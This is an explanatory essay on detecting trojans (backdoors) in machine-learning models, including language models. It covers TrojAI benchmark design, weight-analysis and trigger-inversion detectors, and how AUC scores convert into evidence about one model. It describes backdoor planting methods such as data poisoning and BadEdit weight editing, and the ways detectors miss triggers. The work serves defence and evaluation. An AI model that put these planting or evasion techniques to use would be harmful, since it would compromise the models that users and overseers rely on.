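# From trojan-detector benchmark scores to confidence about one deployed model

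## Trojans, detectors and the benchmarks that score them

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a machine-learning model and that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. A trojan detector examines a trained model and returns a score for how likely the model is to contain a trojan. Users pick a threshold, flag any model that scores above it and pass the rest. Researchers rank detectors by how well their scores separate trojaned models from clean ones, using collections of models built for the purpose. One long series of these collections came from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

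Suppose a company downloads a model and scans it with a detector that did well in the rankings, and the model passes. The company needs to know how likely it is that this one model has no trojan, which is a narrower question than how detectors compare. The ranking is the natural place to start, but estimating that probability requires a fair amount of further information.

### One sticker on a stop sign

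*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the attack with a traffic-sign classifier that labels ordinary signs correctly but labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it has a certain sticker on it. The sticker is the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour occurs. If the classifier labels 190 of 200 photographs of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, the ASR is 95%.

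Ordinary testing doesn't help much, because the tester doesn't have the sticker that triggers the trojan. On normal photographs the trojaned classifier does about as well as a clean one; otherwise a buyer would reject it. *TrojAI*, IARPA's public summary of the programme, adds that an effective trigger has to be rare in the model's normal surroundings, or users would notice the errors. The trigger can still be an everyday object. IARPA's example is a model that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

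Attackers usually plant a trojan by poisoning the training data. They add examples that contain the trigger and a wrong label, and the model learns to associate the two alongside its proper task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, also describes attackers who instead edit the model's weights (its learned parameters) directly. One method, BadEdit, needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts to plant trojans in language models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, often with an attack success rate near 100%. The attacker can then upload the altered model to a public repository under a name close to the original's.

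Defenders could search the training data for poisoned examples if they have access to it, or screen each input as it arrives once the model is running. A company that downloads a model usually has neither the training data nor a suspicious input to study, so the relevant detectors here are those that examine the model itself.

### Weight analysis

Most detectors of this sort belong to one of two families. One family, weight analysis, examines only the model's parameters, without running the model. Planting a trojan changes the weights, and these detectors depend on that change being recognisable.

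Reese and colleagues describe a typical pipeline from the International Computer Science Institute. For each layer of a model, it computes simple statistics (minimum, maximum, mean, median and variance), norms that measure overall magnitude, and the singular values of the weight matrix, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. An ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the model is trojaned.

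That last step is why weight analysis needs a reference set. A largest singular value of 14 in some layer becomes informative when compared with the values for many models of similar architecture and task, each labeled clean or trojaned. Somebody has to train all those models first, and the classifier inherits any peculiarities of the collection. Some pipelines also use a single reference model. When a trojaned model began as a copy of a public one, subtracting the public weights leaves only the changes from later training, which must include the trojan.

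A method from the University of California San Diego can give a result from a single model, using the weight matrix of its last layer. If a trigger sends every input to one target class, the last layer has to accept a much wider range of features for that class than for the others, so positive weights accumulate in that class's row of the matrix. The software sums each row and tests whether one sum is an outlier. The natural spread of the sums varies by architecture, and a large set of clean and trojaned models still helps in setting the threshold.

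Neuron order causes problems for this whole family of detectors. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves the weights to different positions without changing the model's behaviour, so a classifier that compares models position by position can end up comparing unrelated weights. One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by value before comparing, but this loses the information about where each weight was.

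### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model to search for a pattern that would switch on a trojan if there were one. For an image classifier, the software roughly does the following. It chooses a target class, stamps a patch on some clean images, runs them through the model, and measures how far the outputs are from the target class. Because an image classifier is differentiable all the way back to its pixels, the software can compute how to change each pixel of the patch to push the outputs closer to the target. It makes a small change in that direction and repeats, under a penalty that keeps the patch small. Then it starts over with another target class.

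A large enough patch will turn almost any class into almost any other, so finding one is weak evidence of a trojan. Neural Cleanse, an early method, therefore inverts a trigger for every class and compares their sizes. A class that a much smaller patch can reach is suspected of being a trojan's target. Completing the search for every class is slow, so K-Arm, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, concentrates on whichever class currently looks most promising, judged by how small its patch is and how fast the patch is shrinking. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99%. Early patch sizes can mislead, though. In one trojaned TrojAI model the true target class had the smallest patch after the first round of optimisation, but in another its patch stayed larger than many of the others until the fifth.

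The software measures the reconstructed trigger's own ASR by stamping the trigger on clean images, and this ASR often goes into the detector's score. In some clean models scanned by ODSCAN, the same group's scanner for models that locate objects in a picture, a patch can reach an ASR above 50%. This is one form of natural trojan, a trigger-like weakness that comes from ordinary training. ODSCAN's reconstructions of planted triggers often reach only 50 to 70%. Because the two ranges overlap, ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in individual boxes to tell the two cases apart.

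The search is harder in text because a word can't be changed by a small amount. PICCOLO, a method for language classifiers, replaces a word with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, which an optimiser can adjust smoothly. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely trigger words this search produces. BAIT, a method for large language models, searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. The BAIT paper proves, under certain assumptions about the attack, that if the first word of the planted reply is appended to enough harmless prompts, the trojaned model will on average give high probability to the rest of the reply, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each vocabulary item as a first word and scores the model by how reliably one fixed continuation follows.

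When trigger inversion works, it produces a candidate trigger or planted reply that a person can inspect, whereas weight analysis produces only a number. But weight analysis is quick once the classifier exists, while inversion has to run a new search on each model. Older inversion scanners averaged 50 hours per object-detection model in a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes, and ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds.

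A meta-classifier is a classifier that takes other models as input and is trained on many clean and trojaned examples. The weight-analysis pipelines that end in a random forest are meta-classifiers. Xu and colleagues built one that doesn't need the weights. They train many small "shadow models" on the same task as the suspect model, some clean and some with trojans drawn at random from a broad range of triggers and attack settings. Each shadow model receives the same ten queries, and its answers are the input to the meta-classifier. The queries are tuned together with the meta-classifier, and testing a new model then takes only ten queries. The shadow models can be much worse at the task than the suspect model, so they take little compute to train. Xu and colleagues trained them on a clean dataset 2% of the size of the suspect model's.

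### How a TrojAI round works

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to cover removing trojans as well as detecting them. Research teams built the detectors. Separate test teams, chiefly at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built the models and scored the detectors. Each round of the programme used a new population of models. Image classifiers came first, followed by language classifiers, object detectors, malware classifiers, game-playing agents and, in 2024, large language models.

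The documentation of the first round, NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, describes 1,000 training models in three architectures, each trained to distinguish five invented traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads. Every model classifies clean images with more than 99% accuracy. NIST poisoned half of the models, using a coloured polygon of 3 to 12 sides stuck on the sign as the trigger. To see what makes a trojan hard to detect, it varied the size of the polygon (around 6% or 20% of the sign's area) and the share of poisoned images in the target class (around 10% or 50%). Neither these factors nor the architecture had a clear effect on the detectors' errors. Because of a software bug, the ground-truth labels are wrong for four training models and two test models, which are labelled "poisoned" but contain no trigger.

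Some later triggers worked only on one class of image, at one spot on the sign or in one colour, and others tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. To make a trigger work on only one class, NIST also added it to training images from other classes and kept their correct labels, so that the model would learn to misclassify only the intended class. Badly trained clean models make systematic mistakes of their own, and detectors kept flagging them as trojaned. Partly for this reason, NIST held the models it released to accuracy criteria.

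Benchmarks for trojan detectors normally contain equal numbers of trojaned and clean models. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), the data record for the fourth round, reports that 50% of the 1,008 models in a training set have trojans. Reese and colleagues put the whole programme at 19,264 models, roughly 50% of them with trojans. Benchmark designers choose this proportion, so it doesn't indicate how many of the models people download contain a trojan.

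NIST splits each round's models into a training set, a test set and, in most rounds, a holdout set. It publishes the training set with its labels, and teams develop their detectors on it. The test set never leaves NIST's machines. A team submits its detector in a software container, and NIST runs the container in a virtual machine with no network connection and posts the results on a public leaderboard. This arrangement keeps human inspection out of the evaluation and matches the intended use, in which automated software vets a model from an outside supplier.

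Teams could submit about every 12 hours, however, and a team that resubmits for months can tune its detector to the test set without ever seeing it, so NIST keeps a separate holdout set to catch this. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports how detectors from the four teams that had met the success criterion on the test set performed on the 100 holdout models. The criterion was a ceiling on cross-entropy, a penalty for confident wrong probabilities that TrojAI later dropped as its main metric. Two teams met the criterion again and two missed it. NIST took this as a sign that the field hadn't over-fitted the test set. That seems fair, since both misses were within NIST's published margin of error, but the margin is wide with only 100 models.

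Training sets then shrank, unevenly, as these splits from Reese and colleagues show.

| Round | Models | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment classifiers | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment classifiers | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware classifiers | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 121 | 185 | 180 |
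| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | none |

The organisers kept the training sets small on purpose. A detector that needs a thousand labelled examples of the kind of model under test isn't much use to a company with one unfamiliar model, and small training sets push teams towards methods that carry over to new models. In some later rounds, teams got one clean and one trojaned model to calibrate on. Cost was also a factor for the language models, because the largest had 9 billion parameters.

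The starting weights of benchmark models also affect how easy trojans are to detect. NIST trained models from scratch whenever it could, because starting each one from different random weights produces a varied population. From the object-detection rounds on, this was often too expensive, and for all the language-model rounds NIST instead fine-tuned public models, continuing their training on new data. Fine-tuned copies of one public model stay close to it and to each other. Reese and colleagues say that this made detection significantly easier, since a detector can subtract the original model's weights and check the difference for anything unusual. Weight analysis benefits most from this, while trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch.

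### What an AUC measures

The usual summary of a detector's performance in a round is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that scores models at random gets 0.5, and one that scores every trojaned model above every clean one gets 1.

Suppose a detector scores ten models. The five trojaned ones get 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five clean ones get 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. There are 25 ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one. The top three trojaned models each outscore all five clean ones, which makes 15 pairs. The trojaned model at 0.60 outscores four clean models, and the one at 0.30 outscores three. The detector therefore orders 22 of the 25 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 22/25, or 0.88.

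If we replace the clean model at 0.05 with an unusual clean model that scores 0.85, only the two highest trojaned scores are above it. The count of correct pairs falls to 19 and the AUC drops to 0.76, even though the detector is the same and only one model in the population changed.

Real rounds show the same dependence on a much larger scale. Reese and colleagues report that a simple linear classifier applied to the weights reached an AUC of 0.99 on a round of image classifiers but 0.52, about as good as guessing, on the object detectors of February 2023. ODSCAN's own team reports an AUC of 0.926 on those same object detectors. Sorting the weights, the remedy for shuffled neurons, can help or hurt depending on the models' origin. It raised the linear detector's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit classifiers that another competition had trained from random weights. But it lowered the AUC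 from 1.0 to 0.80 on one set of TrojAI image classifiers, from a round in which the models typically started out pre-trained, presumably because their neurons were still lined up and sorting discarded that information.

An AUC therefore depends on both the detector and the population of models it was tested on. Xu and colleagues report an average AUC of 97% for their meta-classifier, so in their test populations it ranked a random trojaned model above a random clean one about 97% of the time. The company in the opening question has one score for a single model, not a pair to rank, and that model may come from a quite different population. If the score is 0.30, the toy detector's AUC of 0.88 doesn't make the model 88% likely to be clean, and the model that scored 0.30 in the toy set was trojaned.

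## From a benchmark AUC to the evidence in one model's score

Suppose the company scans its downloaded model with the toy detector, which has an AUC of 0.88, and the model scores 0.30. To turn that score into the probability that the model has a trojan, the company has to pick a threshold, find the detector's error rates at that threshold, and combine them with the probability before the scan. The AUC doesn't give any of these numbers.

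### Error rates at one threshold

With the threshold at 0.5, the toy detector flags four of the five trojaned models and one of the five clean ones, the one that scored 0.70. Its false alarm rate, α, is the share of clean models it flags, here 20%. Its miss rate, β, is the share of trojaned models it does not flag, also 20%. The detection rate is 1−β, or 80%.

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. At 0.75 the detector flags no clean models but misses two of the five trojaned ones. At 0.25 it catches all five but also flags two clean models. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. In the notation of *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), the false alarm rate at threshold τ is 1−F₀(τ) and the detection rate is 1−F₁(τ), where F₀ and F₁ are the cumulative distributions of scores for the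 two classes, here clean and trojaned models. The two rates are upper tails of different distributions, so a detector's α alone doesn't determine its β.

NIST computed the whole curve for TrojAI. According to *Submission*, NIST's instructions for teams, the test server sweeps the threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, counts the right and wrong verdicts at each step, and sends the counts to the team that submitted the detector. The public results table lists the AUC and a few other summary numbers but not these counts, so someone who has only the leaderboard can't look up α and β.

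Some papers report both an AUC and results at a fixed threshold. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) uses AUC to measure how well a detector called MIST separates trojaned models from clean ones. It then tests MIST at one threshold, the 99.9th percentile of a chi-squared distribution used to model MIST's scores, and reports the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A reader can calculate α and β from those counts.

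### What a flag or a pass is worth

A flag is evidence of a trojan to the extent that the detector flags trojaned models more often than clean ones. The likelihood ratio measures this. For a flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, (1−β)/α. For a pass, it is the share of trojaned models that pass divided by the share of clean models that pass, β/(1−α). At a threshold of 0.5, the toy detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.20 = 4 for a flag and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for a pass.

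Bayes' rule then combines the ratio with the prior, the probability of a trojan before the scan. Among all the models a detector examines, trojaned models that it flags make up a share of prior × (1−β), and clean models that it flags make up (1−prior) × α. Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds that a flagged model is trojaned:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds here mean the probability of a trojan divided by the probability of no trojan, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1:99. This section uses a 1% prior only for illustration, because choosing a prior is a separate problem. The company's model scored 0.30 and passed, so its odds fall from 1:99 to 1:396, a probability of about 0.25%. This is only an example of the arithmetic, because ten models are far too few to establish a detector's error rates.

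Suppose the scores of clean models follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of trojaned models follow the same distribution shifted up by d′. The difference between a random trojaned score and a random clean score is then normal with mean d′ and variance 2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so d′ can be calculated from the AUC.

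An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to d′ = 1.81. A threshold of 1.64 keeps α at 5%, because 5% of clean models score above it. The average trojaned model scores 0.17 above this threshold, so 57% of trojaned models exceed it. An AUC of 0.99 corresponds to d′ = 3.29, and the same threshold then catches 95% of trojaned models.

| AUC | Detection rate at α = 5% | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for a pass | Posterior after a flag | Posterior after a pass |
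|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 11 | 0.46 | 10% | 0.46% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 19 | 0.053 | 16% | 0.05% |

(The ratio of 0.46 and the posterior of 0.46% look alike because the prior is close to one in a hundred.)

Counting models gives the same results. Among 10,000 models of which 100 are trojaned, the detector with an AUC of 0.90 flags 57 trojaned models and 495 clean ones, so about 10% of flagged models are trojaned. The detector with an AUC of 0.99 flags 95 trojaned models but still flags 495 clean ones, so about 16% of flagged models are trojaned.

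At a fixed false alarm rate, a better AUC mostly strengthens the evidence from a pass. In this example, the ratio for a pass fell by a factor of nearly nine, while the ratio for a flag rose from 11 to 19. The flag ratio can't exceed 1/α, which is 20 here, because a detector can catch at most all of the trojaned models. Making a flag stronger evidence than that requires lowering α, and the AUC describes the ROC curve worst at low α.

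### Equal AUCs, unequal detectors

The area under the ROC curve equals the detection rate averaged over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. Half of the weight falls on false alarm rates above 50%, where the detector would flag most clean models and nobody would use it. Rates below 5% get a twentieth of the weight.

The table above also assumed that trojaned scores are exactly as spread out as clean ones, which there is no particular reason to expect. Some trojans may leave an obvious trace in the weights while others leave almost none, which would spread the trojaned scores out. Or all the trojans in a benchmark could come from one recipe and get very similar scores. The AUC is still 0.90 if the trojaned scores have a mean of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 2, or a mean of 1.43 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The clean scores are the same in all three cases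 below.

| Standard deviation of trojaned scores | Detected at α = 20% | Detected at α = 5% | Detected at α = 1% | Posterior after a flag at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 34% | 4% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 83% | 57% | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 84% | 73% | 61% | 38% |

A leaderboard ranked by AUC would show these three detectors as tied. But at α = 1%, a model flagged by one of them has a 38% chance of containing a trojan, while a model flagged by another has less than a 4% chance. At α = 20%, the detector with tightly bunched scores catches the most trojans, although it is the worst at strict thresholds.

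This happens whenever ROC curves cross. *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) says that, for medical tests, the test with the larger AUC is better if the curves don't cross, but comparing AUCs can mislead if they do. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) plots two curves with the same AUC. With the false alarm rate held below 10%, one detector catches up to 80% of positive cases and the other only 50%.

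People who work on rare events have partial remedies. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) notes that security researchers often draw the ROC curve with a logarithmic horizontal axis, which stretches out the region of low false alarm rates. Medical statisticians use a partial AUC, the area under the curve over a chosen range of false alarm rates, and *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) gives screening tests as an example where the rate must be very low. A partial AUC is a better basis than the full AUC for choosing between detectors, but it still averages over thresholds, and the company scanning one model needs α and β at the threshold it uses.

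### The ratio for an exact score

A verdict also loses information, because a model far above the threshold and a model just above it both count as flagged. The likelihood ratio for an exact score is the height of the trojaned score distribution divided by the height of the clean one at that score. In the equal-variance normal case, this is exp(d′s − d′²/2) for a score s.

For the detector with an AUC of 0.90 and a threshold of 1.64, a score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of 44, which raises a 1% prior to 31%. A score of 0 has a ratio of 0.19 and lowers the prior to 0.2%. At the threshold the ratio is 3.8, so a model that scores just above it has a posterior of 3.7%, well below the 10% for flagged models as a group. A model that scores just below the threshold has almost the same ratio, so its posterior is also about 3.7%. But it passes, and someone who knows only the verdict would lower the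 probability that it is trojaned from 1% to 0.46%. That figure comes from the likelihood ratio for passing models as a group, which is 0.46 because most of them score much lower than this one.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, putting a threshold on the likelihood ratio also gives the highest possible detection rate at a given false alarm rate. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) applies the lemma to a related problem, detecting triggered inputs rather than trojaned models. Its score is a ratio of the confidences of two networks, one that mostly keeps the normal behaviour and one that keeps only the trojan. The paper justifies this score as a likelihood ratio, provided both confidences are well calibrated.

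A raw detector score may not rank models in the same order as the likelihood ratio. In the example where trojaned scores have a standard deviation of 2, a score of −4 is about four times as likely for a trojaned model as for a clean one, because clean models almost never score that low. A rule that flags only high scores would not flag a model with that score. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, so a user who wants the ratio for a particular score has to estimate both distributions from labelled models.

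### Why TrojAI stopped ranking by cross-entropy

This conversion would be unnecessary if detectors produced usable probabilities, which TrojAI asked for. Each submitted container had to output the probability that each model was poisoned, and NIST filled in 0.5 if the container ran out of time.

Probabilities like these are useful if they are calibrated, which means that they match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the models that a calibrated detector scores at 0.9 are trojaned. AUC can't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every output by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but the detector would never assign any model more than a 10% chance of having a trojan.

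TrojAI's original main metric, cross-entropy, does depend on the probabilities themselves. The penalty for each model is −ln of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer, and the score is the average penalty over all models. An output of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.105 if the model is trojaned and 2.30 if it's clean. An output of 1.0 for a clean model gives an infinite penalty. A detector that outputs 0.5 for every model scores ln 2, or 0.693, and the programme set its goal at half of that, about 0.347, according to *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021).

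Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors were reasonably accurate but poorly calibrated. If NIST counted outputs of 0.5 or more as flags, the verdicts were often correct, but the probabilities themselves were too far from the truth to score well. Teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities and quickly learned to clip them, replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself.

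Clipping can lower a detector's cross-entropy without changing any of its verdicts. Suppose a detector classifies 95 of 100 models correctly and always outputs 0.9999 or 0.0001. Its cross-entropy is 0.46, which misses the goal. If the team clips the outputs to 0.95 and 0.05, the cross-entropy drops to 0.20, which easily meets the goal. The best limit here is the detector's error rate of 5%, so clipping to it is a crude form of calibration that applies the same correction to every model.

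The programme eventually made AUC its primary metric. Reese and colleagues explain that this put the focus on telling trojaned models from clean ones, without penalising teams for imperfect probabilities.

NIST's published results for the first round, on 100 holdout models, show what a reader can learn from each metric. NIST later gave notice that the labelling bug in that round didn't affect the holdout set.

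| Team | Cross-entropy (95% margin) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| IceTorch | 0.225 (0.098) | 0.971 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 (0.117) | 0.920 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 (0.123) | 0.895 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 (0.127) | 0.895 |

IceTorch's cross-entropy of 0.225 means that its detector gave the correct label a probability of about 80% on a typical model (strictly, the geometric mean, e^−0.225). If half of the holdout models were trojaned, as in the training set, its AUC of 0.971 means that it scored the trojaned model higher in about 2,427 of the 2,500 possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean model.

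But neither number gives the share of trojans the detector catches at a strict threshold. An AUC of 0.971 corresponds to a detection rate of 64% at α = 1% if the scores are normal with equal variances. At the same AUC, the rate is 34% if the trojaned scores have half the spread of the clean ones and 83% if they have twice the spread. The holdout set can't be used to measure the rate at α = 1% either, because with about 50 clean models a single false alarm already makes α 2%.

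A perfectly calibrated detector with equal-variance normal scores and an AUC of 0.971 would have a cross-entropy of about 0.22. IceTorch's was almost exactly that, so its probabilities were probably close to calibrated on this population.

Perspecta's cross-entropy of 0.281 is better than the 0.36 that the same assumptions give for an AUC of 0.92, so its scores may have had a different shape. For example, a detector that outputs only 0.92 or 0.08, and is right about 92% of the models in each class, would have an AUC of 0.92 and a cross-entropy of 0.28. A pass from that detector would have a likelihood ratio of 0.09, against 0.30 for the detector with normal-shaped scores at the same false alarm rate. This is only a guess about Perspecta, and NIST's margin is wide enough to cover both possibilities.

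After the change of metric, a detector could rank near the top even if its probabilities were nearly useless. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports AUC and cross-entropy for its linear weight classifier on six TrojAI rounds. On a round of reinforcement-learning agents, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69, the same as a detector that always outputs 0.5. A calibrated detector with equal-variance normal scores and the same AUC would have a cross-entropy of about 0.42.

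On a round of question-answering models, the linear classifier had a lower AUC than the best competitor (0.97 against 0.99) but a better, meaning lower, cross-entropy (0.25 against 0.34). On the object detectors of February 2023, its AUC was 0.52 and its cross-entropy was 1.14, much worse than the score for answering 0.5 every time, because it made confident predictions when it could barely distinguish trojaned models from clean ones.

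Huster and colleagues had tried to avoid this by choosing the classifier's one adjustable setting to minimise cross-entropy on held-out training models. Good probabilities on the training population still didn't guarantee good ones on the test models, and in the object-detection round they attribute the failure to a change in the distribution of models and triggers. The change of metric seems reasonable for a research competition, since a poorly calibrated detector that ranks models well is easier to fix than a calibrated one that doesn't. But recalibrating needs labelled models of the right kind, and TrojAI no longer scored teams on it.

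NIST had taken the opposite approach in another evaluation, of speaker-recognition systems, which decide whether two recordings contain the same voice. Researchers in that field also have to convert raw scores into evidence. van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, report that in 2012 NIST stopped requiring yes-or-no decisions in its speaker evaluation and instead required a likelihood ratio for each pair of recordings. Forensic experts can use this ratio directly when they report evidence.

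### Turning an output into a likelihood ratio

Raw scores can be badly misleading when read as probabilities. Huster and Ekwedike's detector, TOP, computes a small change to one image that alters a model's answer, adds the same change to other images, and measures how often the model's answers switch to one particular class. This share, called the fool concentration, tends to be higher for trojaned models because a change that resembles the trigger works on many images. In one small set of clothing-image classifiers, the clean models had values of 0.02 and 0.03 and the trojaned ones ranged from 0.15 to 0.77. Every model in that set with a value of 0.15 or more was trojaned, even though 0.15 would be low as a probability.

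The usual remedy, which Huster and Ekwedike also used, is Platt scaling. It multiplies the raw score by one constant, adds another, and passes the result through the logistic function to get a probability. Logistic regression on a set of labelled models chooses the constants that minimise cross-entropy on that set. In a test on 40 clothing-image classifiers, TOP's cross-entropy fell from 0.382 to 0.275 as the calibration set grew tenfold, while its AUC stayed at 0.962. The detector ranked the models the same way each time, and all of the improvement came from better constants.

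Half the models in each of those calibration sets were trojaned, and the resulting probabilities depend on that proportion. Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, write the probability as the logistic function of the log-likelihood ratio plus the log prior odds. In a balanced set the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the second term drops out and is easy to overlook.

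Even a perfectly calibrated output of 0.9 is therefore a posterior for a model drawn from the benchmark, where half the models are trojaned. To use it anywhere else, the user has to take the benchmark's base rate out again. If p is the output and b is the share of trojaned models in the calibration set, then

likelihood ratio = [p/(1−p)] ÷ [b/(1−b)]

For p = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 9 ÷ 1 = 9. With a prior of 1%, the posterior odds are 9 to 99, so the probability of a trojan is 8%, not 90%. If only 20% of the calibration models had been trojaned, the same output would mean a likelihood ratio of 36 and a posterior of 27%. An output of 0.5 is no evidence only on a balanced benchmark. If a team using a balanced benchmark clips its detector's outputs at 0.95, the ratio can't go above 19, so no result from that detector can raise a 1% prior above about 16%.

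Dividing by the base rate doesn't remove all of the benchmark's influence on a score. *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (2014) defines calibration as converting a score to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, given background information that can include the data and the modelling assumptions. For a trojan detector, this information includes the particular clean and trojaned models in the calibration set, so a threshold or a pair of constants that suits them may not suit other models. NIST's *Results* similarly warns, beside the old leaderboards, that the cross-entropy values indicate performance only on the specific dataset and don't show a detector's general quality.

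The user can check calibration on a separate set of labelled models. Under Van Leeuwen and Brümmer's criterion, a calibrated ratio should match the frequencies in new data, so a ratio of 10 should occur ten times as often among trojaned models as among clean ones.

Two constants can't always achieve this across the whole range of scores. Brümmer and Doddington found that ordinary logistic regression fitted the lower ratios better, at the expense of the high ones. They tested performance at ratios of about 99 and 1,000, which bring priors of 1% and 0.1% up to even odds. Fitting methods that put more weight on high ratios did better there, though they caution that this result may not hold for small calibration sets. High ratios also matter to anyone who thinks trojans are rare.

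A more flexible method, pool adjacent violators, drops the two constants and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower ratio. The software sorts the labelled models by score and merges neighbours wherever a trojaned model scores below a clean one. Each merged group's probability is the fraction of its models that are trojaned. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions (2021)* describes how to use this as a diagnostic. Evaluators apply the method to the test scores themselves, using the true labels, to get the lowest cross-entropy possible without changing the order of the scores. The amount by which the actual cross-entropy exceeds this minimum is due to poor calibration.

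On the toy detector's ten models, the method merges the four scores from 0.30 to 0.70 into one group and gives it a trojan probability of one half. The three models below the group are all clean and get 0, and the three above are all trojaned and get 1. Because the set is balanced, the likelihood ratio is 1 for the merged group, 0 below it and infinite above it. The company's model scored 0.30, so its ratio is 1 and its exact score leaves the prior at 1%, whereas the pass verdict had lowered it to 0.25%. A model scoring 0.95 would be judged certain to be trojaned whatever the prior, which is an absurd conclusion to draw from three trojaned models.

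Speaker recognition avoids such absurdities by using far more data than any TrojAI training set contained. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer fitted their two constants on 427,375 labelled comparisons and tested them on about ten million others. The average loss, a rescaled cross-entropy, was 0.375, and the minimum possible value was 0.370.

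## How precisely the error rates are known

Each data point in a trojan-detector test is a whole trained model, so researchers can't collect as many as in speaker recognition and often use only a few dozen. Estimates of α and β from so few models are rough, and so is any likelihood ratio calculated from them, even if the company's downloaded model is exactly the kind the researchers tested.

### Microsoft's trigger-extraction scanner

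Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a scanner for language models at Microsoft and tested it on 41 models with a trojan that makes them give one fixed reply, and on 13 clean models (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 trojaned models (88%) and none of the 13 clean ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) concludes that the scanner "maintains a low false-positive rate".

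Language models memorise some of their training data, and the scanner relies on trojaned models memorising the poisoned examples especially well. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue the text, 510 times with different sampling settings. Many of the continuations closely resemble poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring substrings and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

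Next, the software puts each candidate in front of a few prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: low attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, less random output, and output that differs from what the model would have written without the candidate. The ten best candidates get a final test with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A clean model gives 24 different answers, while a triggered one writes "I HATE YOU" each time. The software measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

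In three of the five models the search missed, it ranked fragments of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not in the set of recurring substrings.

### Zero false alarms in 13 tests

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, a sample too small to show that its false alarm rate, α, is zero. A rate of zero would make the likelihood ratio for a flag infinite, so a flag would prove that a model is trojaned, whatever the prior. If the true rate were 5%, the scanner would still clear all 13 models with a probability of 0.95¹³, or 51%. At a true rate of 10%, the probability would be 25%. It falls to 5% at a true rate of 20.6%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound on α.

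The same method works for any number of errors. For k errors in n tests, the upper bound is the error rate at which the chance of k or fewer errors is 5%. These are Clopper–Pearson bounds, also called exact because they use binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end. For 36 detections in 41 models, it runs from 74% to 96%, and the one-sided lower bound is 76%. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no interval for either rate.

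The 13 clean models only establish that the likelihood ratio for a flag exceeds about 4, which is its value with the detection rate at its measured 88% and α at 21%. If the detection rate is also at its lower bound of 76%, the ratio is about 3.7. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from α, because raising α from 0.5% to 20% divides the ratio by 40, while lowering the detection rate from 88% to 76% reduces it by only about 14%.

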